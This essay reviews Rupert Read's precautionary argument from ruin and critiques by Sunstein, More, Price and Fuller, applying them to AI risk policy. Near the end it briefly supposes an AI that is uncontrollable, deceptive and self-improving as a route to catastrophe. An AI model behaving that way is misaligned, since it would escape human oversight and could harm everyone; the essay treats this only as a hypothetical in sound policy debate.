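# Rupert Read's precautionary stance on AI and its critics

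## Read's argument from ruin and what he says about AI

Rupert Read is a British philosopher and environmental campaigner who argues that technologies able to cause irreversible, system-wide harm should not go ahead until someone has shown they are safe. He is emeritus professor of philosophy at the University of East Anglia and co-director of the Climate Majority Project, which he describes to Prospect as a "moderate flank" to Extinction Rebellion, the protest movement in which he was active from 2018. Climate is still his main subject. *Climate Popularism* (Tilleray, 2026) presents the report Read published in October 2026 with Caroline Lucas, former leader of the Green Party of England and Wales. But he has also written of the "insanity" of a world in which AI is largely unregulated.

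The reasoning behind that word goes back to a dispute over the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it. Defenders of innovation, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the futurist Max More, have attacked the principle since the early 2000s. Few of them name Read. They criticize strong precaution in general or, more recently, proposals to halt AI development.

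### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known statement of the principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is weak precaution because it lets governments consider costs, requires each state to act only as far as its capabilities allow, and does not assign the burden of proof.

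Strong precaution forbids an activity until its proposers show that it is safe. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a risk theorist best known for his work on "black swans" (rare events of extreme consequence that nobody foresaw), defends a version of it with Read and colleagues in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They would stop any action that might severely harm public health or the environment unless its proposers provide scientific evidence that it is almost certainly safe.

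Two years later, Read and Burnham criticised the Rio wording in *Risky Business*. Nobody ever has "full scientific certainty", so a rule that applies whenever it is lacking seems to apply to everything. The 2014 version is stricter than Rio but much narrower. It makes precaution decisive only where the possible harm is ruin, meaning irreversible harm that ends a whole system, such as human extinction. In other cases, precaution is one consideration among several. Taleb and colleagues give smoking as an example. There was a precautionary case against it long before the evidence was complete, but that case did not override all other considerations.

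### Harm, ruin and fat tails

The 2014 argument starts from a distinction between local harm and harm that spreads. The damage from misjudging local harm is limited, so cost-benefit analysis, which means weighting each outcome's gains and losses by its probability and choosing the option with the best total, works well enough there. Harm that spreads through connected systems may have no such limit, and at the extreme it becomes ruin. The term comes from gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses his whole fortune cannot win it back, because he has nothing left to bet.

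Taleb and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis fails when ruin is possible. They measure a harm by adding up the destruction for as long as it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so the sum is infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can offset any chance of ruin.

This is probably the weakest step in the paper. The authors assume that potential gains "are necessarily finite", but a gain that lasted forever, such as one from a technology that averted some other extinction, would be infinite by the same reasoning. With an infinity on each side, the calculation has no answer. A defender can drop the infinity and claim only that the harm of extinction would vastly outweigh any ordinary benefit. That is plausible, but the probability of extinction then matters again, and a small enough one might be worth accepting.

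To decide which activities could lead to ruin, Read and his co-authors look at how the harm is distributed. In a thin-tailed domain, such as human weight, no single event makes much difference to the total, since nobody is heavier than ten average adults. Wealth is fat-tailed, and one person can own more than the poorest two billion. The formal test compares the probability that the sum of many independent events exceeds some very large value with the probability that the biggest event exceeds it alone. In a fat-tailed domain the ratio between these probabilities approaches 1 as the value grows, which means that when the total damage is enormous, one event nearly always accounts for it.

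On this account, tails are fat when shocks are linked, because linked shocks reinforce each other instead of averaging out, as independent ones tend to. The authors cite the financial crash of 2008, which surprised risk managers who had relied on data from a calm period going back to the 1980s.

The argument also implies that a person who distrusts climate models has more reason for caution than one who trusts them. Greater uncertainty about a model widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions, and when ruin is possible, the bad outcomes count for more because no good outcome can undo them. The same reasoning would apply to a person who thinks that nobody can predict what AI will do. It assumes that the doubt does not change the average expectation, so it does not rebut the claim that the models are biased towards alarm.

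Exposures fall into four quadrants, depending on whether they are thin-tailed or fat-tailed and local or systemic. Thin-tailed local exposure is safe, and thin-tailed systemic exposure allows calculated risks. Fat-tailed local exposure calls for rigorous risk management. The precautionary principle applies only to exposure that is both fat-tailed and systemic.

Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops in that last quadrant but leave out small-scale nuclear energy. They reason that engineers have studied meltdowns, leaks and waste for decades, and that even a bad accident at one plant would do damage far short of global. They would invoke the principle for nuclear power in large quantities. Modified crops can cross with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the two. Farmers also grow them over huge areas, and in 2014 they made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American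 soybeans. A harmful variety from traditional breeding tends to die out where it arose, whereas an engineered one can be in most of a country's fields before anyone notices a fault.

The weak point in the argument is the step from a gene spreading widely to its causing ruin. A gene could reach every field on Earth and do very little. Read and his co-authors don't estimate the chance that a modified crop brings down an ecosystem. They think they don't need to, because their method "relies on probability theory without computing probabilities" and they ask only whether global harm is possible. But whether a given gene could do that much damage is a question about biology. They compare biologists who say so to carpenters who claim authority over roulette because they know how to build the wheel. Anyone who applies the argument to AI faces the same problem and has to describe a believable route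 from the technology to ruin.

### What repetition does to a small risk

The 2014 paper also makes an argument about repetition, which doesn't depend on ruin being infinitely bad. If every exposure carries the same independent chance of ruin, p, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The paper's example of a risk that looks small is one in ten thousand. At that level, the chance of ruin is about 63% after 10,000 exposures and above 99% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable". Read and Burnham compare repeated exposure to jumping off a two-storey building, which a person might survive once, but not if he keeps doing it.

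All of this depends on p staying the same. The table starts each case at one in ten thousand, or 0.01%. If the risk then halves at each exposure, the total is 0.01% plus 0.005% plus 0.0025% and so on, which never passes 0.02%. For independent exposures, ruin is certain in the long run only if the separate risks add up without limit or one of them is 100%.

| How the risk changes from one exposure to the next | Total chance of ruin |
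|---|---|
| Stays the same | 9.5% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 |
| Shrinks in proportion to the number of exposures so far (a half, a third, a quarter of the first) | 0.14% after a million exposures, though it reaches 100% in the limit |
| Halves each time | Never above 0.02% |
| Doubles each time | 62% after 13 exposures |

If each new generation of AI models counts as an exposure, the argument depends on which row fits. Developers who learn from every release might reduce the risk quickly. If the models' abilities grow faster than anyone's means of controlling them, the risk per release rises, and the total climbs far faster than in the paper's own example. The theorem doesn't determine which of these will happen. Taleb and colleagues rightly point out that many trials without ruin do not prove the next one safe, just as a player of Russian roulette learns little from having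 survived. This is a reason to distrust reassuring track records, but it is not evidence that the risk is constant.

The rule also has a condition that is important for AI. According to the University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?*, an article on Read's research, advocates of an action that could end in ruin must show that this risk is zero, provided that some alternative avoids it. The rule therefore tells people to take the safe option where one exists, but gives no verdict where every option carries some risk of ruin. This standard of proof is also higher than in the 2014 paper, which requires near-certainty. No one could show that any technology of consequence carries zero risk, so the rule is a ban under the zero-risk standard and a demanding test under the 2014 one.

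Taleb and colleagues also prefer removing a dangerous activity to adding a safeguard, because safeguards have side effects. That preference favors halting a risky AI project over building a second AI to police the first. Critics commonly object that the rule would keep people from crossing the road and that a ban on modified crops risks famine. Taleb and colleagues reply briefly that traffic deaths do not spread and that bad economic and agricultural policies cause hunger.

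### From "Peak Robot" to "Stupid AI"

The test cases in 2014 were crops and reactors. Read turned to intelligent machines in December 2016, in *The Rise of the Robot*, an article for the environmental magazine The Ecologist, and was mostly dismissive. He predicted that automation would be temporary, because robots need metals, plastics and a permanent supply of concentrated energy, and he expected shortages and pollution to cut these off within a generation or two. He guessed that "Peak Robot" would come within about 20 years if humanity reined in its impact on the planet, and within about 50 if it did not and the systems behind robotics collapsed. Neither deadline has passed yet. The physicist Stephen Hawking had worried about a robot apocalypse, but Read thought that clever people would do better to worry about runaway climate change, reckless geoengineering and reckless genetic engineering.

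By 2024 Read had added AI itself to his list of dangers. On 24 September 2024 he gave an online keynote, *What is to be done?*, at the University of Vienna's two-day conference *AI and the Planet in Crisis*. In the abstract, he still finds it "very doubtful", on philosophical and ecological grounds, that anyone will create a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He denies that present systems deserve to be called artificial intelligence, and says they have less purpose of their own than an amoeba.

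Read sees the danger in "Stupid AI", powerful software with no grasp of the physical world, controlled by people who profit from it. He thinks commentators exaggerate the threat of AI consciously driving a catastrophe and probably underrate the threat from those who gain money and power from AI. He argues that AI is likely to speed up several crises that already worsen one another, and he lists disinformation, polarisation, accidental nuclear war, financial collapse, dangerous synthetic biology and high energy use. He also fears that human relationships will slowly weaken as deepfakes become personal. He concludes that AI "could quite easily destroy or at least massively diminish humanity". His abstract has little room for argument, and it gives no probabilities and little detail about mechanisms.

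Read's author page on the environmental website Resilience lists more recent articles, from March and April 2026, on climate impacts, the climate movement and the collapse of civilisations, but none with AI in the title. In Vienna he spoke of policy and "political contestation" but did not ask for a pause in developing the most capable AI systems. The nearest thing to strong precaution in AI politics is probably the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public support. The call puts the burden of proof where Read would put it, but it concerns a technology that he doubts anyone can build. It is unclear whether he signed it or the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

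### Ruin without superintelligence

An obvious objection is that Read's positions are inconsistent. If superintelligence is not coming, it is unclear how AI would cause ruin, and without a risk of ruin, his own 2014 rule leaves AI to ordinary risk management. Read does not address this objection or mention the 2014 paper in the Vienna abstract, so the reply has to come from elsewhere.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates decisive AI risk, an abrupt event that kills or permanently cripples humanity, from accumulative risk, in which the widespread use of AI gradually weakens political, economic and military systems until some trigger makes them collapse together. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, illustrates the distinction with banking in a commentary on how humanity might survive AI. No single bank sets out to cause a financial crisis. Banks ran down their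 cash reserves for years, and nothing went visibly wrong while they could still borrow from each other. After a certain point, a shock could spread through all of them.

This scenario fits Read's position closely because no machine in it needs a purpose of its own, and the harm spreads through connections, as the 2014 paper requires. It also strengthens the case against waiting for evidence, because a system that absorbs every shock until it reaches a tipping point produces few of the small accidents that regulators usually learn from.

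Still, it only partly supports his argument. The banking system recovered after 2008, so the crash was a systemic harm and not ruin. Several items on Read's list, such as polarisation and damaged relationships, are also serious, but it is hard to see them ending humanity by themselves. Nuclear war and engineered pathogens come much closer, but those dangers already exist, so Read must claim that AI makes them more likely. That is believable, though how much more likely is an empirical question, and one would have to subtract whatever AI does to make such disasters less likely. The remedy may also differ. For accumulative risk, Vredenburgh suggests monitoring and stress-testing the whole system, as central banks have done since the crisis, and a society could do that without stopping AI development.

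Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, also worries about the scope of a precautionary rule. Releasing one slightly better model adds almost nothing to the total risk, so a rule with a threshold would permit it and might even require it for its benefits. The same rule would probably favor caution if it were applied to all such releases together. The precautionary principle doesn't specify which scope is right, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short-term view. Read has a better answer to this than most defenders of precaution, because his argument from repetition is about the whole series, and its point is that the danger lies in each step seeming harmless on its own. But he still needs to say what belongs in the series, whether every use of AI or only the most powerful models. He could avoid the problem by demanding zero risk from each release, but that would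 forbid nearly all of them.

AI has also advanced considerably since the Vienna talk. As of December 2026, the strongest systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. If intelligence means the ability to solve hard problems, Read's claim that nothing yet deserves to be called artificial intelligence is no longer tenable. His point about the amoeba is harder to test, because it concerns whether a system has purposes of its own, which proving theorems cannot settle. His doubt about superintelligence looks weaker than it did in 2024, at least as a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

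Read writes that AI is dangerous "precisely because" it is not intelligent, but his conclusion that AI is dangerous holds without that premise. Most of the dangers he lists would be at least as worrying with a more capable system, because a better tool for designing pathogens or producing disinformation gives more power to whoever controls it. Progress in AI does undermine his ranking of the dangers. While AI seemed stupid, he could dismiss the idea of it causing a catastrophe by itself as hype, but that is much harder to defend for systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

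## Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every choice

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Cass Sunstein argues that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all". Doing nothing can also be dangerous, so a rule that forbids every dangerous step also forbids doing nothing.

Sunstein made this objection eleven years before Read's paper with Taleb, and aimed it at the environmental declarations of the 1990s. One of them, the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, came from a meeting of scientists, officials and activists who wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof. Sunstein takes strong precaution to mean that governments must regulate any activity that might harm people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost, as long as the risk has some minimal scientific plausibility. He accepts weak precaution, which he considers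 a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand proof of harm before they accept any rules.

### Arsenic in drinking water

One of Sunstein's examples is the American limit on arsenic in drinking water. The limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to lower it to 10. Estimates of the lives this would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year. A precautionary regulator would apparently have to assume the worst and lower the limit.

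But the lower limit would cost more than $200 million a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close local water companies and leave people to dig private wells, where the water could be worse. The spending might also kill people by making them poorer. One estimate was one death for every $7.25 million spent on regulation, and another was one for every $15 million. By the first estimate, the lower limit would cause nearly 30 deaths a year.

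Sunstein doesn't endorse these estimates, but his argument doesn't require them to be right. Strong precaution lets regulators act on speculative evidence, so speculative evidence about the dangers of regulating has to count too. Both limits, and any limit between them, therefore break the rule. He finds the same problem in drug approval, where long testing protects patients from bad medicines but also deprives them of good ones, and in nuclear power, where a ban might mean burning more coal.

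A defender could reply that a sensible regulator would compare the risks and choose the smaller. Sunstein agrees, but says that precaution amended this way looks more and more like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. His objection is strong because it leaves defenders of strong precaution with a rule that either forbids everything or is no longer distinctive.

### Why the principle seems to give guidance

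Sunstein argues that strong precaution forbids every choice, but that many people think it tells them what to do because they see only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they would miss without it. They also judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. For example, everyone knows that arsenic is a poison, but the danger of a private well is less obvious. Many also believe that nature is benign, though Sunstein cites a study that traced only 25 of England's 1,265 yearly cancer deaths from radiation to human sources.

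People also overlook the side effects of precautions. Parents in New York demanded that the city remove asbestos from its schools, although experts thought the risk was small. They changed their minds when the work kept the schools closed for weeks.

The most striking evidence comes from a study in which probability hardly mattered to people when an outcome frightened them. The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For a $20 penalty at the same odds, the answers were $1 and $18.

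Taleb and colleagues reply that such experiments leave out consequences. In fat-tailed domains the harm can be much larger than people expect, so a strong reaction to a small probability may be sensible. They add that Sunstein's examples of bias often come from researchers who used thin-tailed models. Their reply is a fair warning against applying laboratory results to human extinction, but it doesn't explain the shock experiment. The shock was the same at both probabilities, so its size cannot justify paying almost as much to avoid a 1% chance as a 99% chance. The 2014 paper's own method is similarly insensitive to probability, because if ruin is infinitely bad, a 1% chance of it and a 99% chance have the same infinite expected harm.

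Still, explaining why people find a principle attractive doesn't show that it is wrong. A person might fear a disaster because of a vivid film and be right to fear it.

### What Sunstein later accepted

Sunstein already considered maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, in his 2003 article. He thought it "not an implausible suggestion" where nobody can assign probabilities. He objected that it would lead regulators to direct their limited resources to whatever they understood least, and that learning more about a danger is sometimes much better than responding to its worst case.

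Sunstein has since moved some way towards precaution. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes two narrower principles. Where a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option", paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. Where a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives his reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. So his psychology can also support precaution, since people who overreact to a harmless shock may underreact to the end of civilisation.

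Irreversibility needs a careful definition, however. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) points out that every loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only one way. Extinction would be irreversible in both of the narrower senses he suggests, a loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein still calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, because it is likely to reduce well-being. But he finds it attractive under certain conditions, for instance when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. That is a small concession, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend the same thing. *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) goes further, arguing that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information about probabilities and the worst case is disastrous enough. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty,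 after Frank Knight, for situations where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein weighs maximin again and mentions AI as a possible case for it. He says that some people appear to think AI creates an uncertain risk of catastrophe, including human extinction, and asks what the right response would be if it does. He describes his concluding paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists. Citing him for or against a halt to AI therefore goes beyond what he concludes there.

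### The reply that precaution is only for ruin

In the 2014 paper, Taleb and colleagues criticize Sunstein by name for failing to distinguish thin tails from fat ones and local harm from global ruin. This is a reasonable criticism of his 2003 article, which applies the same argument to arsenic and global warming. But they cite none of his other work, and by 2014 he had been defending special treatment for catastrophes for eight years.

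Their main answer is to apply strong precaution only to risks of ruin, which deals with most of his examples. Neither arsenic in the water nor slow drug approval could end humanity, so the 2014 rule leaves both to cost-benefit analysis, as Sunstein prefers. It also leaves out crossing the road, where one pedestrian's fatal mistake may even teach others to take more care.

Genetically modified food is a harder case, because Taleb and colleagues do think that it could cause ruin. Sunstein argues that a ban might also kill people, by depriving them of cheaper or healthier food. His example is golden rice, a variety engineered to supply a precursor of vitamin A. Taleb and colleagues compare citing famine as a reason to allow such food with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They also say there are other ways to help, such as adding vitamins to ordinary food or using less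 American corn for ethanol.

Their rule still gives an answer here. Malnutrition is terrible but it isn't ruin, so avoiding possible ruin takes priority. But if no safer remedy works, the rule requires a society to accept any number of deaths short of ruin to avoid even a tiny chance of ruin. That is hard to defend without a believable account of how the crop would cause so much damage.

The two sides disagree less about nature than they seem to. Taleb and colleagues say they trust nature for its track record, not because they think it is good. Life has survived an enormous number of small natural variations over some three billion years, and no new technology has been through anything comparable. Sunstein grants that interfering with natural systems can cause trouble. He objects to people assuming that natural things are safe, and the argument from long survival doesn't depend on that assumption.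 However, nobody would be here to examine the record if life had died out, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Sunstein would probably agree most with the paper's preference for removing a danger over adding a safeguard. The paper supports this preference with a list of medical treatments that did unexpected harm, such as thalidomide, and Sunstein argues that regulation can do unexpected harm too. The paper also recommends barriers that keep a failure local.

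It isn't always clear, though, what counts as removal. Stopping a technology before anyone uses it changes little. But by 2014 modified varieties already dominated American corn fields, and replacing them would have been a large intervention in the food supply, with its own side effects. The preference for removal therefore works best early, when there is also the least evidence of danger.

### Read's appeal to Wittgenstein

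Sunstein named his argument in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), a short version written for the magazine *Regulation*. Read takes up that name in a later article, *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, where he claims that precaution about serious threats with no known upper limit "escapes the criticisms normally made of it".

Read begins with a person who stays at home forever to avoid traffic. He says this person isn't being cautious, because a life without exercise brings dangers too. Precaution has to consider the whole situation, and it applies to harm from inaction as well as from action. This answers the caricature well, but it concedes Sunstein's demand that regulators look at the risks on every side.

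Read then considers a different worry, that the principle would oblige people to guard against anything they can imagine. His example is a Giant Pumpkin that takes revenge on the Earth. He takes his reply from *On Certainty*, in which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that a doubt needs grounds and makes sense only if some things are taken as certain. Read argues that precaution likewise concerns only threats that people have some reason to believe in. He admits that no formula separates these from mad ones, but thinks judgement is enough.

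Read's argument is probably enough to answer the pumpkin example, but Sunstein never relied on mad threats. He had already excluded them by requiring scientific plausibility, and the dangers he cites, coal smoke and contaminated wells, are real. Read also names the political theorist David Runciman, who had claimed that the precautionary principle gives no way to distinguish mad threats from sane ones. Read's argument works better against him.

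Judgement helps less with AI, because informed people disagree about whether an AI takeover is a credible threat. Read says in this article that he is "less bothered" by a robot apocalypse than some others are, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Read and Bostrom could agree on the precautionary principle and still disagree about whether it applies to an AI takeover.

In a note, Read calls Sunstein's approach "highly problematic" but welcomes the room it leaves for an "anti-catastrophe principle", which he thinks is not far from his own view. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much decisions should rely on probabilities.

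### When both choices could end in ruin

AI makes this disagreement especially pressing because it might prevent a catastrophe as well as cause one. Suppose it could help stop an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. There would then be some chance of ruin whether or not people build it.

Treating ruin as infinitely bad doesn't settle the choice, because both options then risk infinite harm. Maximin doesn't settle it either, because the worst outcome of both options is extinction. The paralysis Sunstein described therefore returns within the small domain that Read reserved for precaution, and it affects Sunstein's own later concession as much as Read's rule.

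The obvious fix is to choose the option with the smaller total chance of ruin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin this century without advanced AI, and that AI would halve it. If AI also brought a 1 in 100 chance of causing ruin itself, the total would rise about tenfold, and people should not build it. If AI instead brought a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total would fall to about 6 in 10,000, and refusing to build it would be more dangerous.

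This repaired rule keeps much of what Read wants. Faster growth or cheaper goods still cannot justify any increase in the chance of ruin, and nobody needs exact figures, only a judgement about which chance is larger. But adopting the rule means abandoning the 2014 paper's claim that one can apply the principle without computing probabilities. Read suggests in another note that people need to know, at most, whether the harms they want to prevent are worse than the harms they might risk. When both harms are extinction, neither is worse, so people have to compare their probabilities. The rule also has the uncomfortable consequence that anyone following it strictly would have to sacrifice the welfare of billions of people to reduce the chance of ruin by one in a trillion.

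Read could argue that the risks of building AI and of forgoing it are rarely close. If life's long survival shows that natural catastrophes on this scale are very rare, even after allowing for survivorship bias, then building a dangerous AI to guard against asteroids adds more risk than it removes. That reasoning doesn't cover dangers that people have created recently, such as engineered pathogens. For those, he and his co-authors would presumably want to stop the dangerous research rather than build an AI to defend against it. This is sensible where it is possible, but a method for making a pathogen can't be withdrawn once it is public.

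Read also relies on the proviso that people must avoid a risk of ruin where a safer alternative exists. In the climate article he denies that anyone has to choose between modified crops and heavy pesticide use, and he tells people to look for a third option. The history of solar power partly supports him. In 2003 Sunstein allowed that it might offer a way out of the choice between coal and nuclear plants, but noted problems of "feasibility and expense". Solar has since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, but that took many years, and power stations burned coal in the meantime.

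For AI, the third way might be to build narrow systems that design vaccines or detect outbreaks, while holding back the most capable general ones. If the narrow systems provided most of the protection at much less risk, Read's rule would give a clear answer and Sunstein's objection would be much weaker. Whether they would is a technical question. They would also have to arrive in time, and they would carry some risk themselves, since a tool that designs vaccines may help someone design a pathogen. The proviso answers the objection if a safer third option exists, but it doesn't establish that one does, and comparing the options means estimating probabilities again.

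### Price's lower bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a more modest rule, which doesn't treat any harm as infinite. The rule is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was answering a *Nature* editorial, not Sunstein. The editorial had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

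Price argues that those who want to set aside the risk of extinction bear the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it. Criminal courts put the heavier burden on the prosecution for a similar reason, since convicting an innocent person is so bad. Read wants developers to show that their technology is safe before they go ahead, whereas Price asks critics to show that the danger is negligible before they drop the subject. If the critics fail, Price's argument implies that people should take the risk seriously, not that AI must stop.

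Price recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure in the space shuttle, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. He suggests comparing AI with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and calls this rate a very crude upper limit on the risk that might be acceptable.

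Even that limit is looser than his own rule implies. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. To match the expected deaths in NASA's target for a crew of seven, the risk would have to be below about one in 100 trillion. No developer could demonstrate a risk that low for anything, so requiring it would amount to a ban on building AI, much like Read's zero-risk standard. It is also unclear whether a flight corresponds to one release of a model, one year of its use or the whole history of AI.

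These difficulties hardly matter if Price's rule only governs which risks deserve attention, because investigating a danger means giving up little compared with halting a technology. Used this way, the rule withstands Sunstein's objection. It applies equally to a catastrophe AI might cause and one it might prevent, and people can study both at once, though they cannot both build the technology and refrain from building it.

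## More's proactionary principle and the case for innovation by default

Max More's proactionary principle reverses the burden of proof that Read defends. Under it, people may develop a new technology unless someone shows a good reason to restrict it, and anyone who wants a restriction must account for its drawbacks. More was criticizing the Wingspread Declaration and the environmental treaties that had adopted the precautionary principle, not Read, whose paper with Taleb came ten years later.

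The idea came out of a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, which More chaired and which promoted life extension and human enhancement. Speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey.

### From seven rules to ten

In the first draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, More set out seven rules. The first places the burden of proof on "those who propose restrictive measures", and he kept it in the later versions. Most of the others are meant to ensure that new technology is judged fairly. Under these rules, regulators should rely on the available science, not public alarm, and treat natural dangers on the same basis as technological ones. They should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, consider the opportunities a restriction would remove, and keep any restriction in proportion to the likely harm.

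More's July 2005 revision of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) lists ten principles, although the text gives the number as nine. He now asked for disinterested experts and a devil's advocate, and added a rule that decision makers should set a trigger for reviewing each decision when conditions change. He also changed the opening, so that the duties created by the value of innovation applied to anyone deciding whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology, rather than only to people who wanted restrictions, as in 2004. This gave developers responsibilities too, but not the burden of proof. By November, More had added a rule about respecting people's different values in an almost final version of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005).

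More (2006) described the result as "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". That seems wrong, because a burden of proof decides the cases where evidence is missing, and More's decides them in the innovator's favor. He was more accurate in 2023, when he wrote that the principle begins with a presumption in favor of the freedom to innovate.

### Proven threats and ruin

Some of these rules fit Read's position well. More gives irreversible harms priority over transient ones. He also discounts a harm according to how easily people could adapt to it, which would mean no discount for extinction.

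In *Perils, Part 5* (2010), an instalment of a draft chapter, More objects that irreversibility alone doesn't make a change important. Read and the environmental scientist Tim O'Riordan partly agree. In *The precautionary principle under fire*, they call the Rio Declaration's phrase "serious or irreversible" slightly unfortunate because it might oblige people to guard against trivial harms, but they then wonder whether any truly irreversible change is trivial.

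More and Price disagree about evidence. More puts immediate threats before distant ones and proven threats before hypothetical ones, and he would consider a restriction only if the harm is both severe and significantly probable. A small chance of extinction might therefore never qualify, however bad extinction would be. Under Price's rule, the worse the harm, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention.

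More's priorities can also conflict. Suppose one threat will certainly kill a million people and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion. The second threat has the higher expected toll, eight million deaths, and More tells decision makers to prefer the measure with the highest expected value. But he also tells them to put the more certain threat first. He gives no rule for resolving this conflict, unless the order of his list is a ranking, in which case the more certain threat takes priority.

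Read thinks that if we wait for proof of ruin, it will come too late. Nobody would board a plane that only 99% of experts thought safe. In *Precaution vs Promethean*, he points out that there can be no evidence of events that haven't happened yet, and that there is little about very rare ones. He and O'Riordan add that scientists are trained to avoid false alarms, although missing a real catastrophe would be far worse.

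This is a strong objection to More's rule if one reads it literally. Extinction can't be a proven threat until it has happened, so it would always come last. More's reason for the rule is his complaint that under strong precaution, activists need only raise questions about a possible harm, and the innovator must then spend money answering them. A reasonable position between the two would count indirect evidence, such as near misses and laboratory tests. Read's view that precaution applies only to threats people have some reason to believe in is compatible with this position.

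More also demands equal treatment of risks. He notes that breeders have used radiation and toxic chemicals to cause random mutations in crops, and have brought between one and two thousand such varieties to market with almost no regulation. Genetic engineering is more precise but faces much stricter rules. Read and O'Riordan reply that opponents of modified crops needn't approve of mutation by radiation either. This position is consistent, but it implies objecting to more of existing agriculture than defenders of precaution usually mention.

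### More on AI

More applied his principle to AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. The futurist David Wood, who also expects great benefits from advanced AI, replied. According to Wood (2023) in *The rise of AI*, More borrowed a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe from the writer Rohit Krishnan. The AI would have to be uncontrollable, deceptive and self-improving, among other things, and multiplying the eight probabilities gives a very small number.

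If each condition had an even chance, for example, all eight would hold only 0.4% of the time. Wood objects that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, so people should add probabilities instead. Four independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each would together give a nearly 19% chance of one. Another problem with multiplying is that the conditions are connected. A deceptive AI is harder to control, so each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. If each then came to 90%, the product would be 43%.

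More replied in the comments under Wood's post that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up listing obstacles to disaster instead. He still thought such a list mostly suited the AI doom scenario, but agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks.

Wood also drew Read's distinction between harm and ruin, without mentioning Read. He thought people should be free to make local mistakes and learn from them, but that a risk of global ruin calls for a different approach. More's reply, the nearest he has come to addressing Read's argument about AI, was mainly about institutions. He expected a central AI agency to follow its own incentives and fall under the influence of the industry it regulates, and cited American nuclear regulation as a warning. He preferred legal liability, product recalls and insurance. He also denied that he wanted the benefits of AI as fast as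 possible, arguing that his proposals would slow development compared with doing nothing.

More returned to the subject in 2025 with essays including *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, which he lists on his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. In January 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, because it might stop people dying of old age.

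Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More also doubts whether current language models will lead to superintelligence or solve aging in the near future. Read doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence at all, so the two men are closer on the forecast than on what to do about it. More's doubt weakens both sides of his argument, because if superintelligence is far off, a takeover is less urgent and a delay does less harm.

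### Fuller's embrace of risk

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, made More's principle bolder. More wants regulators to weigh risks fairly. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller says people should embrace risk as an opportunity and sums up the attitude as "No pain, no gain". He would keep precaution as a side constraint, with the burden of proof on whoever invokes it. He thinks no laboratory experiment or simulation can replace what people learn by trying a technology in the real world.

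Fuller accepts that innovation will hurt people, but he treats their losses as something to compensate, while defenders of precaution see them as irreversible. Compensation works for an injured patient or a ruined farmer, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

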